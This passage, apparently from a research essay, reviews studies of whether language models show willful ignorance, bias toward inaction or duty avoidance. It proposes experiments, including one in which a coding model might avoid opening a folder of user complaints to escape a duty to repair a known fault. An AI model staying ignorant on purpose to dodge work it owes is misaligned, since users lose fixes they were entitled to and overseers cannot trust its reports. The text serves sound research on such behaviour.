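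Eight models showed this pattern in between 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (Gemma 3 12B) of scenarios. In each of three model families, the larger model showed it less. Gemini tended in the other direction, recommending stepping in both times in 23% of scenarios. These figures overstate how common the bias is, because the researchers selected scenarios on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was about 30% in the selected scenarios and 12% in the others.

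Language models do not avoid every hard decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that they expressed indecision much less often than people did when choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Models may therefore favor inaction even though they are willing to give an answer.

A bias toward inaction is different from duty avoidance. A model that advises a driver to leave a deer suffering already knows about the deer, so if there is a duty to help, the model is recommending a breach of that duty. But the two can look the same when staying ignorant requires no action, as in the original hidden-payoff game. An experiment on models therefore needs a version in which the model must act to stay ignorant.

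People can also use a model as an excuse to avoid responsibility, even if the model itself avoids nothing. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which people delegated a task to an AI system. About 25% cheated when they had to give it explicit rules, and over 85% did when they could set a vague goal such as maximizing profit.

### The missing experiment

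As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from giving a language model the hidden-payoff game or a dictator game with a quiet exit. Tony Hua, who studied how beliefs about other people affect willful ignorance, has planned a study of language models using the hidden-payoff game. In April, the registry entry for Hua (2026), *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, still listed the study as in development.

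Hua reasons that if people stay ignorant to protect their self-image, a model without a self-image should not. The plan compares a version with visible payoffs, a version with hidden payoffs, and a control in which the decision-maker receives all the money. A model would show evidence of moral wiggle room if it looked at the hidden payoffs less often when another person's money was at stake and also chose selfishly more often when payoffs were hidden.

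The comparison with the control is well suited to measuring inattention, as Exley and Kessler's similar comparison was for people. But a model could copy the human pattern from its training text without a self-image to protect, so a positive result would not show why it stayed ignorant. The planned samples are also small. With 40 runs per condition and rates near one half, the margin of error on a difference is about 22 percentage points, more than the 16-point effect Exley and Kessler found in people. About 770 runs per condition would reduce the margin to 5 points. This need not be expensive, since Zhang ran 20,520 episodes for about $68.

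A fuller experiment would keep the visible and hidden versions and add the one that Grossman and van der Weele used with people, in which the model could look only after committing to a choice for each possible state. Some prompts would also impose a duty to choose the fair option if the model learned that the recipient would otherwise lose out. The cost of fulfilling that duty would vary from nothing to several dollars, while looking stayed free. The main explanations then make different predictions:

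| What drives the model | Before choosing, no stated duty | Before choosing, with a costly duty | After choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | Looks | Looks | Has little reason to look |
| Its own payoff | Has no reason either way | Avoids looking | Has no reason either way |
| Excuse-seeking | Often avoids looking | Often avoids looking | Looks more often |
| Inattention | Looks at some steady rate | Looks at the same rate | Looks at the same rate |

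The prediction about the model's own payoff assumes that the model would obey the duty once it knew. A model that would ignore the duty gains nothing by not looking. A model driven by its payoff also has no reason to stay ignorant when the fair option costs nothing, so if the duty still reduced looking, that would suggest a cause other than money.

Researchers would also need to check whether a model was repeating the results of a famous experiment. Bin Tareaf did this for the ultimatum game by paying responders 40 points whenever they rejected an offer. Responders should then have rejected any offer below 40, but only one model in twelve set its threshold accordingly. In the hidden-payoff game, researchers could similarly make the fair option pay more. A model that still left the payoffs hidden and took the other option would probably be repeating the known result.

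Researchers could test for a quiet exit just as easily by giving the model both the standard and the private versions of Dana and colleagues' game. If the model left only when the recipient would otherwise find out about the game, it would be behaving like the students in that study, though again it might have learned this from descriptions of the study in its training data.

Dollar amounts in a prompt may mean little to a model, so the most useful version of the experiment might use ordinary work instead. A model could be given a programming task and a folder of user complaints that it was free to open. One complaint would describe a fault, and the instructions would require the model to repair any fault it knew about. The researchers could vary how much work the repair took while keeping the folder equally easy to open. If longer repairs made the model open the folder less often, but only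 when it had a duty to make them, it would be avoiding the duty rather than the reading.
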